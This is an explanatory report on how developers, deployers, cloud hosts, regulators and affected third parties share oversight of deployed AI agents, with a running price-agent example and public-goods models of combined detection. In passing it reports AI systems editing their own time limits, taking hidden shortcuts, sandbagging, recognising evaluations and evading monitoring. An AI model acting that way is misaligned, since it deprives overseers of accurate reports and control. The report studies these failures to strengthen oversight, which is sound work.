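# Distributed AI oversight when participants differ widely in their capacity to detect and respond

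## Who watches AI systems in use, and what each has to do

In distributed AI oversight, several organisations share the job of watching AI systems after their release and stopping them or limiting the damage when something goes wrong. These organisations include the companies that develop the systems, the businesses and public bodies that deploy them, the firms whose servers they run on, regulators, public safety institutes, and third parties whose websites or customers the systems affect. The term *participant* covers each of these organisations and any automated monitor it runs.

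AI systems tested before release still need to be monitored in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most such tests take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. Monitoring matters more for AI agents, in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the outcome and repeats, often on computers that belong to somebody else.

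### One agent, five participants

Suppose a developer trains a language model, builds a price-monitoring agent around it, and serves the model to customers over the internet. A retailer deploys the agent to track its competitors' prices. The agent's software runs on a cloud company's servers and collects prices from an online shop that has no dealings with the developer, the retailer, or the cloud company. A regulator has legal powers over some of these parties. One night, a faulty stopping condition makes the agent request the same pages repeatedly, and the shop's website becomes extremely slow.

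*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a misconfigured price monitor that accidentally overwhelms an outside service to show how evidence is split between organisations. The model's developer logs every call to the model, with the input, output, time, session and account. It cannot see what the agent then does in the world, or the tools and filters that the retailer running the monitor has put around the model. The outside service sees the requests, where they come from and the damage, but nothing in that traffic identifies the model, session or account. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Their analysis assumes that a vendor hosts the model. If the retailer ran the model on its own machines, there would be no vendor log to search.

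The retailer wrote the agent's instructions. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users of AI, such as the retailer, understand their own purposes best but may know nothing of limitations that arose earlier in the supply chain. The cloud company hosts the environment in which the agent runs, but in the usual division of roles, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), it does not control the model, the outside tools or the customer's code. Its monitoring products may not help much. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records of agent runs, compares the products of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and finds that each observes mainly its own model runtime and none produces a record that is portable across vendors. Since the price agent's model runs at the developer's end, the host may see little more than that its machine is busy.

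Regulators are the furthest removed from AI systems in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites two European provisions for monitoring after release, Article 72 of the EU AI Act for high-risk systems and Commitment 3 of the EU code of practice for models with systemic risk. A price monitor would probably fall under neither. Even where these provisions apply, companies do the monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act leaves regulators relying largely on what companies report before a product reaches the market, with periodic updates afterwards.

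An observer without privileged access, such as a researcher working from public sources, has even less to work with. For agents that businesses host in the cloud, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists misconfigured dashboards and exposed trace files among the few public traces, and these appear only after some other safeguard has failed. The price agent is typical of AI supply chains, where, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each actor can see and control only the components it manages.

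### Six steps from problem to remedy

Between the first bad request and the end of the harm, participants have to complete six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | In the case of the price agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Data about the problem reaches a participant | The shop's server logs the requests |
| Recognise | The participant identifies the data as a sign of a problem | An engineer sees that these are not shoppers |
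| Report | The participant warns someone who can do more about it | The shop looks for whoever runs the agent |
| Receive | The warning reaches someone able to judge it | The developer's abuse team reads the message and looks for the session |
| Act | A participant stops the system or limits the harm | The developer suspends the account, or the retailer switches the agent off |
| Confirm | A participant checks that the harm has ended | The shop watches its traffic return to normal |

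A participant's *detection capacity*, which covers the first two steps, is the probability that it notices a problem that occurs where it is watching, at a stated rate of false alarms. *Response capacity* is the ability to receive a warning, judge it and stop or limit the harm in time to be useful. A *weak participant* has little of one or both capacities, but it may be large and act in good faith. *Escalation* is passing a warning to another participant with more authority or capacity.

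Observing a system and recognising its failures are different tasks, though both look like "monitoring". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) explain that an overseer must understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, and how it responds to change, before they can detect a failure, and that auditing old logs achieves nothing if the auditor cannot work out from them what happened. They also distinguish oversight from control. Control combines observation with the capacity to act directly, whereas oversight may consist of indirect observation with no subsequent intervention. An anomaly detector that alerts a human therefore prevents harm only if that human has some means of control.

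A participant can be strong at one step and nearly useless at the next. The shop knows its normal traffic and will notice the flood within minutes, but it doesn't know whom to contact. It can block the addresses sending the requests, which protects the shop but leaves the agent running. The developer could warn the retailer, throttle the account or terminate it, but a request to read a price page looks ordinary in its logs. Chocron and colleagues note that even if the shop guesses the right developer and sends a complaint, the complaint gives the developer no efficient way to find one session among the many it is serving. After suspending an account, the developer still can't see the shop's traffic, so it needs the shop to tell it whether it suspended the right one.

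Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately found anomalies in the evaluation from which it had come. Nobody knew whose agents were responsible until the two investigations connected. Investigators can usually make such a connection in a single case by combining records and legal process. Chocron and colleagues worry about volume, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. They propose planting a distinctive phrase in material that the agent will read, so that the developer can search its logs for it. This works only if the developer keeps logs and cooperates.

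Practitioners are unsure about the middle steps too. At the workshops behind the survey by Rao and colleagues, participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a conventional security flaw, when to pass information up or down the supply chain, or what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It is good evidence that informed people are confused about procedure, but it does not measure how often warnings fail to reach the right people, and it predates the incidents of 2026.

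### Four reasons for failing at a step

The cloud company might do nothing about the runaway agent for any of four reasons. It *cannot see* the problem if its monitoring does not cover outgoing requests. It *cannot judge* the problem if it has the data but no tool, and nobody on shift, to tell a runaway agent from a busy one. It *may not act* if its engineers understand what is happening but a contract forbids them to interfere with a customer's software. It *will not act* if it has the access, the skill and the right to intervene but holds back because the retailer is a paying customer and the shop is not.

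All four appear in the material that Rao and colleagues collected. Workshop participants complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Others said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and that qualified staff were hard to hire. On authority, the survey cites work on activity logs, which may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. On incentives, participants said that organisations gain little by reporting incidents and that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it.

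Unequal capacity mainly concerns the first two reasons. A lack of legal power or motive can also prevent any response, but the remedies are law, contracts and penalties, and gaining the power or motive does not make a participant better at detecting problems. But the shop cannot tell the four versions of the cloud company apart, because in each one the requests keep coming and nobody answers. The evidence that would distinguish them is in the company's internal logs and messages, which the shop has no right to read.

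Asking a company why it doesn't monitor its AI systems may not settle the question either. A privacy commitment to a business customer can be a real obstacle to sharing data, but a company that would rather not share can also use it as an excuse. The reasons also merge over time. A firm with no incentive to monitor will not buy the tools or hire the people, and after a few years it really cannot judge problems. It may not even realize this. One workshop participant warned that a shortage of AI experts leads to both blind spots and overconfidence. Mistaking one reason for another can lead to the wrong remedy, such as fining a company that lacks access or giving better tools to one that prefers not to look.

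### Three levels of shared governance

How much one participant can make up for another's failure depends on the rules that bind them both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts deployments into three levels by the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents.

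At the first level, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. If the retailer's price agent only passed figures to the retailer's own purchasing agent, the retailer could inspect and stop both. In *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, such as an online marketplace with terms of participation. Each organisation still governs its own agents, while a common framework, which the members or a mediating operator may set up, governs what passes between them and provides assurance about the participants. In an *open environment*, there is no central authority, and an agent may meet counterparties whose owners and aims nobody has verified. The price agent operates in an open environment because the shop never agreed to any terms.

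An organisation moves from one level to the next by deciding where to deploy its agents, even if the agents become no more capable. A retailer that supervises its purchasing agent well inside its own network faces a different problem when it uses the same agent on the public web. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible enough for the responsible humans to interpret it and intervene. By default, that visibility stops at the boundary between organisations, because each has its own logs, identity records and monitoring, and somebody has to build a way to connect them.

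One consequence is what the report calls the *population-scale monitoring gap*, in which a deploying organisation may see everything its own agents do and still be unable to observe a wider pattern they take part in. The report describes a hypothetical market, such as energy retail, in which many customers send agents to find the cheapest supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, a crowd of agents switches to it at once. The supplier responds by raising its price, the crowd moves to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. Each agent has done exactly what its owner wanted, so an owner who examined the agent's every decision would find nothing to report.

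Raising each participant's detection capacity does not close this gap, because the fault lies in the interaction between agents. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from theory, arguing that language models that each comply with their rules can still fail collectively when they interact. Both works mainly argue about what is likely to happen rather than document what has happened. Bisconti's group leave experimental validation to later work, and Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, found that as of mid-2026 organisations seldom deliberately connected their agents to one another. The nearest large precedent they cite is the 2010 "Flash Crash", which involved no language models. Algorithmic trading contributed to the crash, in which US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value.

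A federation can try to watch the whole population by pooling its members' data or having the marketplace operator look across them. In an open environment no operator stands between the agents, so by default nobody can see the whole population. Cloud providers are a partial exception. *Signals in the Noise* observes that a small number of them run the computing behind frontier models, and that any agent relying on such a model has to route its reasoning through them. Such a provider might notice thousands of customers' agents changing their behavior in the same way at once. It would still be on the developer's side of the observability gap, able to see the model calls but not their effects, and it would miss any agents that used a competitor.

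### Five participants with numbers attached

A small example makes it possible to compare different ways of combining unequal participants. Five of them, A to E, watch the same AI deployment. Their detection capacities are:

| Participant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of noticing a problem | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, and the letters do not correspond to the developer, the retailer or anyone else in the case of the price agent. Each number is the probability that a participant notices a problem that occurs where that participant is watching. It means little without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that reported every session as dangerous would score 1.0 and be useless. To calculate a result, we also need to specify whether the five tend to miss the same problems and what each can do after noticing a problem or receiving a warning.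 The ability to respond matters because E, who notices one problem in ten, may be the only participant with the power to switch the system off.

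## How unequal today's AI overseers are

The detection capacities of participants A to E were invented, and real organisations rarely publish anything comparable. The available evidence covers which organisations have legal authority, how many people they employ and what they can see, and it shows large differences in all three.

### National authorities in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states enforce the rules for most AI systems built on them (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service). By 2 August 2025, each state had to name two kinds of authority. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The notifying authority approves the bodies that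 assess high-risk systems before they are sold.

Most states missed the deadline. A month later, ECO News, in *Portugal is not alone* (2025), counted seven states on the Commission's official list, and in March 2026 Marcelin found eight national contact points there. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks each country's progress, reported on 17 June 2026 that nine states had designated both authorities, twelve had partly done so and six had designated neither. In November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, the Greek news outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Ευρώπη* (2026), reported that 16 states still had not complied, which leaves eleven of the 27 that had. Of the 16, six had no authority and ten had made only a provisional choice that needed formal approval.

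These counts use different criteria, so the rise from seven to eleven is only a rough guide. Hungary is one of the six states without an authority in the November report, but the Future of Life Institute had counted it as complete in June because a government decree gave the task to a minister. The institute also counted Denmark as complete because of a law in force since August 2025. A year after that law took effect, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. By contrast, the law firm CMS concluded in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the member states had complied. Its total of around 2,000 probably includes the many bodies that already police the safety of ordinary products.

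We also learn little about an authority's expertise from its designation. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, but it lets each state decide which body does the work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and Finland's list includes its energy and medicines regulators. Spain created a specialised AI agency in 2023. A medicines regulator may be very good at judging an AI system that reads X-rays but not know how to respond to an AI purchasing agent that is out of control.

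In a state with no market surveillance authority, a complaint about an AI system may have no official recipient, so even a correctly identified problem may get no response. Fundamental rights authorities are a partial substitute. All 27 EU states have named such bodies, which can request documents about certain high-risk systems, and Austria has 19 of them although it has no market surveillance authority. Some governments do not seem to treat this as urgent. When the Commission pressed Estonia to set up its supervision, the responsible minister said that decisions could come early in the next parliament's term and that she would prefer central EU oversight, as ERR News reported in *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

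### Public bodies that can test a model

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has far more staff than a state with no authority, but reports of its size vary. The European Commission counts more than 125 people in six units, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Agence Europe) quoted a Commission vice-president's figure of more than 140. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. So roughly 40 people are available to examine the most capable models for 27 countries.

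The EU AI Office has found it hard to recruit more staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities and that two hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists, including some highly regarded researchers. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites that recommendation and adds that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models. The office therefore can't easily make up for its staff shortage by hiring outside help.

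More staff would not solve every problem. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Yet the EU waited months to test Mythos, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, following US export control orders, and a team of 400 would not have shortened the wait. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

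The office also depends on developers to explain how they monitor their models. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) observed that governments had little visibility into how different sectors were using AI. On 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office made its first formal requests for information, asking developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The requests are a sensible use of a new power, but they don't let the office monitor the developers' traffic directly.

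The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation founded in 2023, has a different strength, which is that it designs its own tests. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it compared how well AI models and PhD-level experts write laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. It also studies whether the tests can be trusted, which few regulators of energy or medicines are equipped to do. A national authority that received a worrying report about a model could ask such an institute to investigate, but the authority would need enough expertise to recognise that the report was worrying.

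### Developers and the businesses that use their models

A developer that serves its own model can combine several kinds of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring what the model does, testing its behaviour, reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working on a task) and probing its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). The retailer with the price agent sees only the agent's results and whatever else the developer and the software vendor choose to show.

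In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied what overseeing an agent requires in practice, through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there gave coding agents routine tasks and then examined the outputs, traces and logs. Some agents appeared to have completed a task until a closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. These reviewers were scientists who knew the subject and had set aside time for checking, and a shop manager glancing at a dashboard between deliveries would catch less.

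Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention when it fails. The first two contribute to detection capacity and the other two to response capacity. Many products give users a pause button, which helps only if the user can tell that something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent.

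One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Its testers could see the attempted edit, but a customer who received only the finished paper would have had no reason to suspect anything. The laboratory study and the Sakana example show how failures escape a user's notice, but neither shows how often users miss them.

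Part of the gap is in bargaining power. Passi and Singh recommend that deploying organisations insist on access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. A bank with a large contract may get these terms, but a small retailer that accepts a standard agreement probably won't.

Better access does not guarantee that a developer will use it well. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK institute published in May 2026, concludes that existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures if developers had applied them. Responsibility inside a company can also be unclear. An analysis of the public record on AI labs, described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, found a named role that could approve a model for temporary use before an audit had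 finished, but no role responsible for withdrawing it. A lab may have assigned that job without disclosing it, but an outsider with an urgent warning wouldn't know whom to contact.

### Models that anyone can download

All of the developer's advantages depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls or can observe. But some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. The consequences can be worked out from how the copies run, without an experiment.

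A developer that serves a closed model can compare each customer's requests with everyone else's and suspend an account. If a retailer runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer can do neither. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If the retailer's price-checking agent floods a shop's website with requests, only the shop, the retailer and perhaps the company that owns the servers might notice.

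A skilled retailer could be better placed with a downloaded model, because it can keep the full reasoning text and attach probes to the internal activations. A closed provider doesn't have to offer either. Most retailers, however, have nobody who knows how to do this. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has the same access and can remove any monitor that came with the software. Downloading therefore widens the range of detection capacities among deployers at both ends, and the developer can no longer see activity across all customers. A hosting company that runs the model for many businesses can restore some of that view, but only for its own customers.

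Detection capacity alone does not capture this difference, because it covers only the places where a participant is watching. Suppose participant A is a developer that notices 90% of the problems in its own traffic, but half of all use of its model takes place on downloaded copies. If problems are equally common in both halves, A notices 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of all problems with the model. A could still truthfully report a 90% detection rate, so anyone comparing overseers needs to know both the detection rate and the share of use that it covers.

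### How oversight may get worse, and who would notice

Even the best-placed participants may lose some of their capacity. Taylor and colleagues based *Loss of Oversight* on 25 interviews with experts from frontier developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, as well as a literature review and their own analysis. They concluded that current methods largely work on today's systems but rely on features that may not last, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate.

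Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example of an oversight method that could be lost. It currently provides the most informative signal available because many models work through complex problems in text that people or other AI systems can read. A model that reasoned in its internal state would leave no such text. Memory could also become unreadable if systems stored it as lists of numbers instead of text. Tests before release become less informative when a model recognises them and adjusts its behaviour, which some models already do. Monitoring a model's actions would still be possible after all these changes, but it works well only when harmful actions are obviously incriminating, unlike a request for a price page.

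The interviewed experts disagreed on important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace readable text and whether monitoring and blocking a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm. The researchers themselves judged how likely each pathway was and how badly it would damage oversight. "Likely" meant a 55–75% chance before AI research is fully automated. These are informed forecasts by people who develop oversight methods, and nobody has yet measured a decline across the field. In a personal comment, Taylor described present oversight as fairly decent, since people can usually catch an AI system that deliberately does something bad. There are early signs of change, however. In September, Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, performed better than its predecessors but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

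Some of this loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties on which oversight depends. These include how much a model can work out without writing anything down, whether its internal representations change during training, and whether it can get past a monitor. Anyone who can query the model can usually test the first by making it answer immediately, without reasoning text, and scoring the answers. Tracking changes in internal representations requires access to the weights or activations, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can do it. A retailer or regulator would still receive reports from the same monitoring tools, and if those tools were catching less, the drop in alerts might look like an improvement. Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to state which properties their safety claims rely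 on, and to forecast whether those properties will hold, so that the claims do not "silently expire".

The loss would also affect the two unevenly. The shop never had access to the model's reasoning, so it would see as much as before. The developer would lose its best source of evidence and have to judge the agent by its actions, much as the shop does. The gap between them would shrink because the developer had become weaker, and every deployer that relied on the developer's monitoring would be less protected without having changed anything itself.

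### What a proper test would record

Nearly all the figures above describe inputs. We can't tell from the AI Office's count of 40 safety specialists whether they would notice most serious problems in a model or hardly any. A larger budget buys people and computing power, but the wait for Mythos shows that an overseer can have both and still lack a model to examine. The number of authorities is even less informative, as the range from eleven compliant states to 2,000 bodies suggests.

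Asking participants to rate themselves has the same weakness as countries' self-assessments in public health. A company has reasons to give a flattering answer, and one with poor monitoring may sincerely believe that it has few problems because it has found few. Internal audit can provide a better answer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logging, monitoring and incident response among the things a developer's internal auditors could check. An auditor can establish that alerts reach the right person and that somebody reads them. To find out how many problems never produce an alert, the auditor needs some known problems to check against.

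Auditing games provide cases with known answers, because one team builds a hidden flaw into some AI models and another team tries to find it. The UK institute used such a game in December 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Researchers applied the methods, so the game did not measure whether a cloud company's night shift would notice a problem. Joint tests, in which institutes from several countries evaluate the same model, can show that two teams reach different results, but they can't show which team was right unless somebody planted the flaw and knows the answer.

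A test of the price agent's overseers could use a mock shop and an agent designed to flood it with requests. The testers would start the agent on an ordinary night without warning the staff on duty. They would then record when each participant first had data about the flood, recognised it as a problem and sent a warning, and when someone received the warning, stopped the agent and checked that the requests had ended. A single score for "monitoring" would not show where the process broke down. If the shop noticed the flood within three minutes but its warning sat unread in the developer's inbox for two days, the shop's detection was fine and the developer's capacity to respond was poor.

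The testers would also need to plant several kinds of problem and keep the results separate. Taylor notes that flaws a model itself is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor that makes it misbehave in rare circumstances, are usually much harder to catch than deliberate misconduct. A participant might score 0.9 on floods of requests and 0.1 on backdoors, and an average of 0.5 would hide that difference. The record should list which problems each participant missed, because two monitors with the same score may have missed different ones. It should also state what access each participant had, so that a low score caused by missing logs is not mistaken for a lack of skill.

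Small tests give very uncertain results. A participant that finds 18 of 20 planted problems has an estimated detection capacity of 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. A test this small could not distinguish participant A, at 0.9, from participant B, at 0.8. If the participant found 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 0.85 to 0.93.

The test also needs harmless sessions to measure the false alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarm in 300 of them, the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a developer serving a million harmless sessions a day would have to deal with 10,000 false alarms daily.

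The test is hard to make realistic because staff who know about it watch more closely than usual, and the AI system may behave differently too. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise an evaluation may appear harmless until it is deployed. Testers can avoid this second problem by scripting a flood of requests from the agent, but they then measure only how well people detect that script.

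The participants also have to agree to be tested. A company can run exercises on its own staff, and a marketplace can make taking part a condition of membership. In an open environment, where the shop and the retailer have no common rules, nobody can require either to be tested. The organisations that volunteer will probably be those that expect to do well, so published results could make overseers as a whole look stronger than they are.

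## When the weakest participant decides the result

How well participants A to E protect everyone together depends on both their individual abilities and the *composition rule*, which determines how their separate efforts combine into the level of protection that all of them get. We therefore can't work out that level from their test scores alone, even if the scores are accurate. The same five participants catch almost every problem under one rule and about one in a hundred under another.

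### Three rules and the cases between them

The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for anyone else. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what community members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. The three basic rules are given below, where xᵢ is the contribution of participant i and X is the protection that everyone gets.

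| Rule | Formula | An oversight task that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Reading a large backlog of agent logs |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Keeping a model's weights secret when several firms hold copies |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Finding a flaw in a model that everyone uses |

Under the *summation rule*, contributions add up. Two reviewers who each read logs from 500 sessions cover as much as one who reads 1,000. Under the *weakest-link rule*, the lowest contribution sets the result for everyone. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so when several firms hold copies, the weights are only as safe as the firm with the poorest security keeps them. Under the *best-shot rule*, only the highest contribution counts. Once one team has found a flaw in a widely used model and told the others, nobody gains from finding it again.

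According to Hirshleifer, the weakest-link rule tends to arise where each member can veto the total, as if each were responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule tends to arise where there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might win it. The rule can change from one step of a case to the next. One alert engineer is enough to recognise a runaway agent, but if copies of it run at five hosting companies, the harm continues until the slowest company has shut its copy down.

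Many tasks fall between these rules. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them with weights, X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, this is summation, and if w₁ is 1 and the others are 0, only the smallest contribution counts. If the weights fall gradually, the weakest participant matters most but the others still matter.

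Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, cover the same ground, and the cases on the best-shot side too, with a single formula:

X = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The a's are weights, and ρ determines how easily one participant can make up for another. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. With equal weights, it approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards infinity. Cornes and Hartley call the cases below 1 "weaker-link" and those above it "better-shot".

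### The five participants under each rule

Participants A to E have detection capacities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The calculations below assume that their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by A does not make a miss by B more likely. This assumption fails if participants share blind spots.

Suppose all five watch the same activity and one alarm is enough. A problem escapes only if everyone misses it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.005. The group therefore detects 99.5% of problems. A pure best-shot rule would give only A's 90%, but B, C, D and E sometimes catch what A misses. (They also add their false alarms to A's.)

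If each participant instead watches a separate fifth of the activity and problems fall at random, the group detects the average of the five scores, 54%. This is summation divided by the number of participants. If all the problems fall in the fifth with the worst monitoring, which is E's, the group detects 10%.

A chain of escalation, in which a warning has to pass through all five participants before anyone can act, is worse still. If each number is the probability that a participant recognises the warning and passes it on, the warning gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.013, or 1.3%. This is below E's 10% because the other four lose some warnings too.

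| How the five combine | As they are | E improves from 0.1 to 0.5 | A improves from 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All watch the same activity and one alarm is enough | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| Each watches a separate fifth and problems fall at random | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Each watches a separate fifth and problems go to the weakest | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| A warning must pass through all five | 1.3% | 6.5% | 1.4% |

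When everyone watches the same activity, improving A helps more than improving E. Either improvement changes the detection rate very little, but A's cuts the number of missed problems to a tenth, while E's cuts it by less than half. In the other three set-ups, improving E helps more. However, E gains 0.4 and A only 0.09, and the last few points of a high score may be harder to gain than the first few of a low one. When problems fall at random, each extra point helps equally, whoever gains it.

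When problems go to the weakest participant, E's improvement to 0.5 raises the result only to 30%, because D, at 0.3, is now the weakest and the problems move to D's fifth. E's rise from 0.1 to 0.3 helped everyone, but its rise from 0.3 to 0.5 adds nothing until D improves as well. For the group to reach 60%, both D and E would have to match C. Anyone who pays to strengthen the weakest participant should therefore find out how far ahead the next weakest is.

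A weaker-link task gives less extreme results. Suppose five offices must each process a case file in turn, and the five scores are their speeds. Their overall speed is the harmonic mean, which is Cornes and Hartley's formula with ρ = −1 and weights of one fifth. It is 0.29, well above E's 0.1 but far below the plain average of 0.54. Raising E's speed to 0.5 increases the overall speed to 0.53, while raising A's to 0.99 leaves it at 0.29.

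### Who does the work and who free-rides

These calculations treat each participant's capacity as fixed, but organisations choose how much to spend on monitoring, and their choice depends on what they expect others to do. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses that choice for computer systems. Participant i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, so its expected payoff is P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system works. More effort raises P, but by less and less. Varian looks for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no participant can do better by changing only its own.

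Under summation, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, makes all the effort. Once it has done as much as it wants, further effort would cost each of the others more than it is worth to them, so they free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so nobody does more than the participant with the lowest ratio is willing to do. The group may settle anywhere between zero and that limit, because nobody gains from being the only one to do more.

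Suppose P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), so that a participant acting alone would stop at a reliability of 1 − c/v. A developer with v/c = 20 would aim for 95%, and a retailer with v/c = 2 would aim for 50%. Under summation, the developer provides 95% and the retailer does nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, they reach 50% at best, and the developer cuts its effort to the retailer's level although it would be willing to do more.

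Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, with the participant who has the highest ratio doing all the work. Cornes and Hartley show that under best-shot any of several participants may end up as the only contributor. If the retailer's ratio were 15, for example, the developer would be better off relying on the retailer's 93% than providing 95% itself. It would also be stable for the developer to do the work and the retailer to free-ride. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, the free-rider's payoff is twice the contributor's, even though the two have identical incomes and preferences.

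When the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the work may also fall to someone who is not the cheapest provider, because, as Varian points out, that person can still have the highest benefit-cost ratio. For example, a shop that loses sales whenever an agent floods its website may build expensive defences because the developer, who could stop the agent for much less, has little to gain from doing so.

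Something similar could happen with the companies that supply computing power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated infrastructure providers among the groups least vulnerable to AI risks and assigned them comparatively low responsibility. If the experts are right, a cloud company gains little from better oversight. When others need its help, for example to shut down a copy of an agent, that small gain would limit what everyone else can achieve.

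Adding participants also has opposite effects under the two rules. In Varian's model, when participants value success equally but differ in how burdensome they find effort, a larger group is likely to include someone who finds it very easy, which makes a summation system more reliable, and someone who finds it very burdensome, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

### Settling on a low level

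Under the weakest-link rule, the weakest participant limits how well a group can do, and the group may not reach that limit. Cornes and Hartley observe that theorists usually expect groups to settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but that experiments only partly support this expectation. Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt it, because a weaker-link game has just one equilibrium, which need not approach the best one as the game approaches the weakest-link rule. In their simplest example, with five identical participants who value private spending and protection equally, each ends up contributing a sixth of its income, although all five would be better off contributing half.

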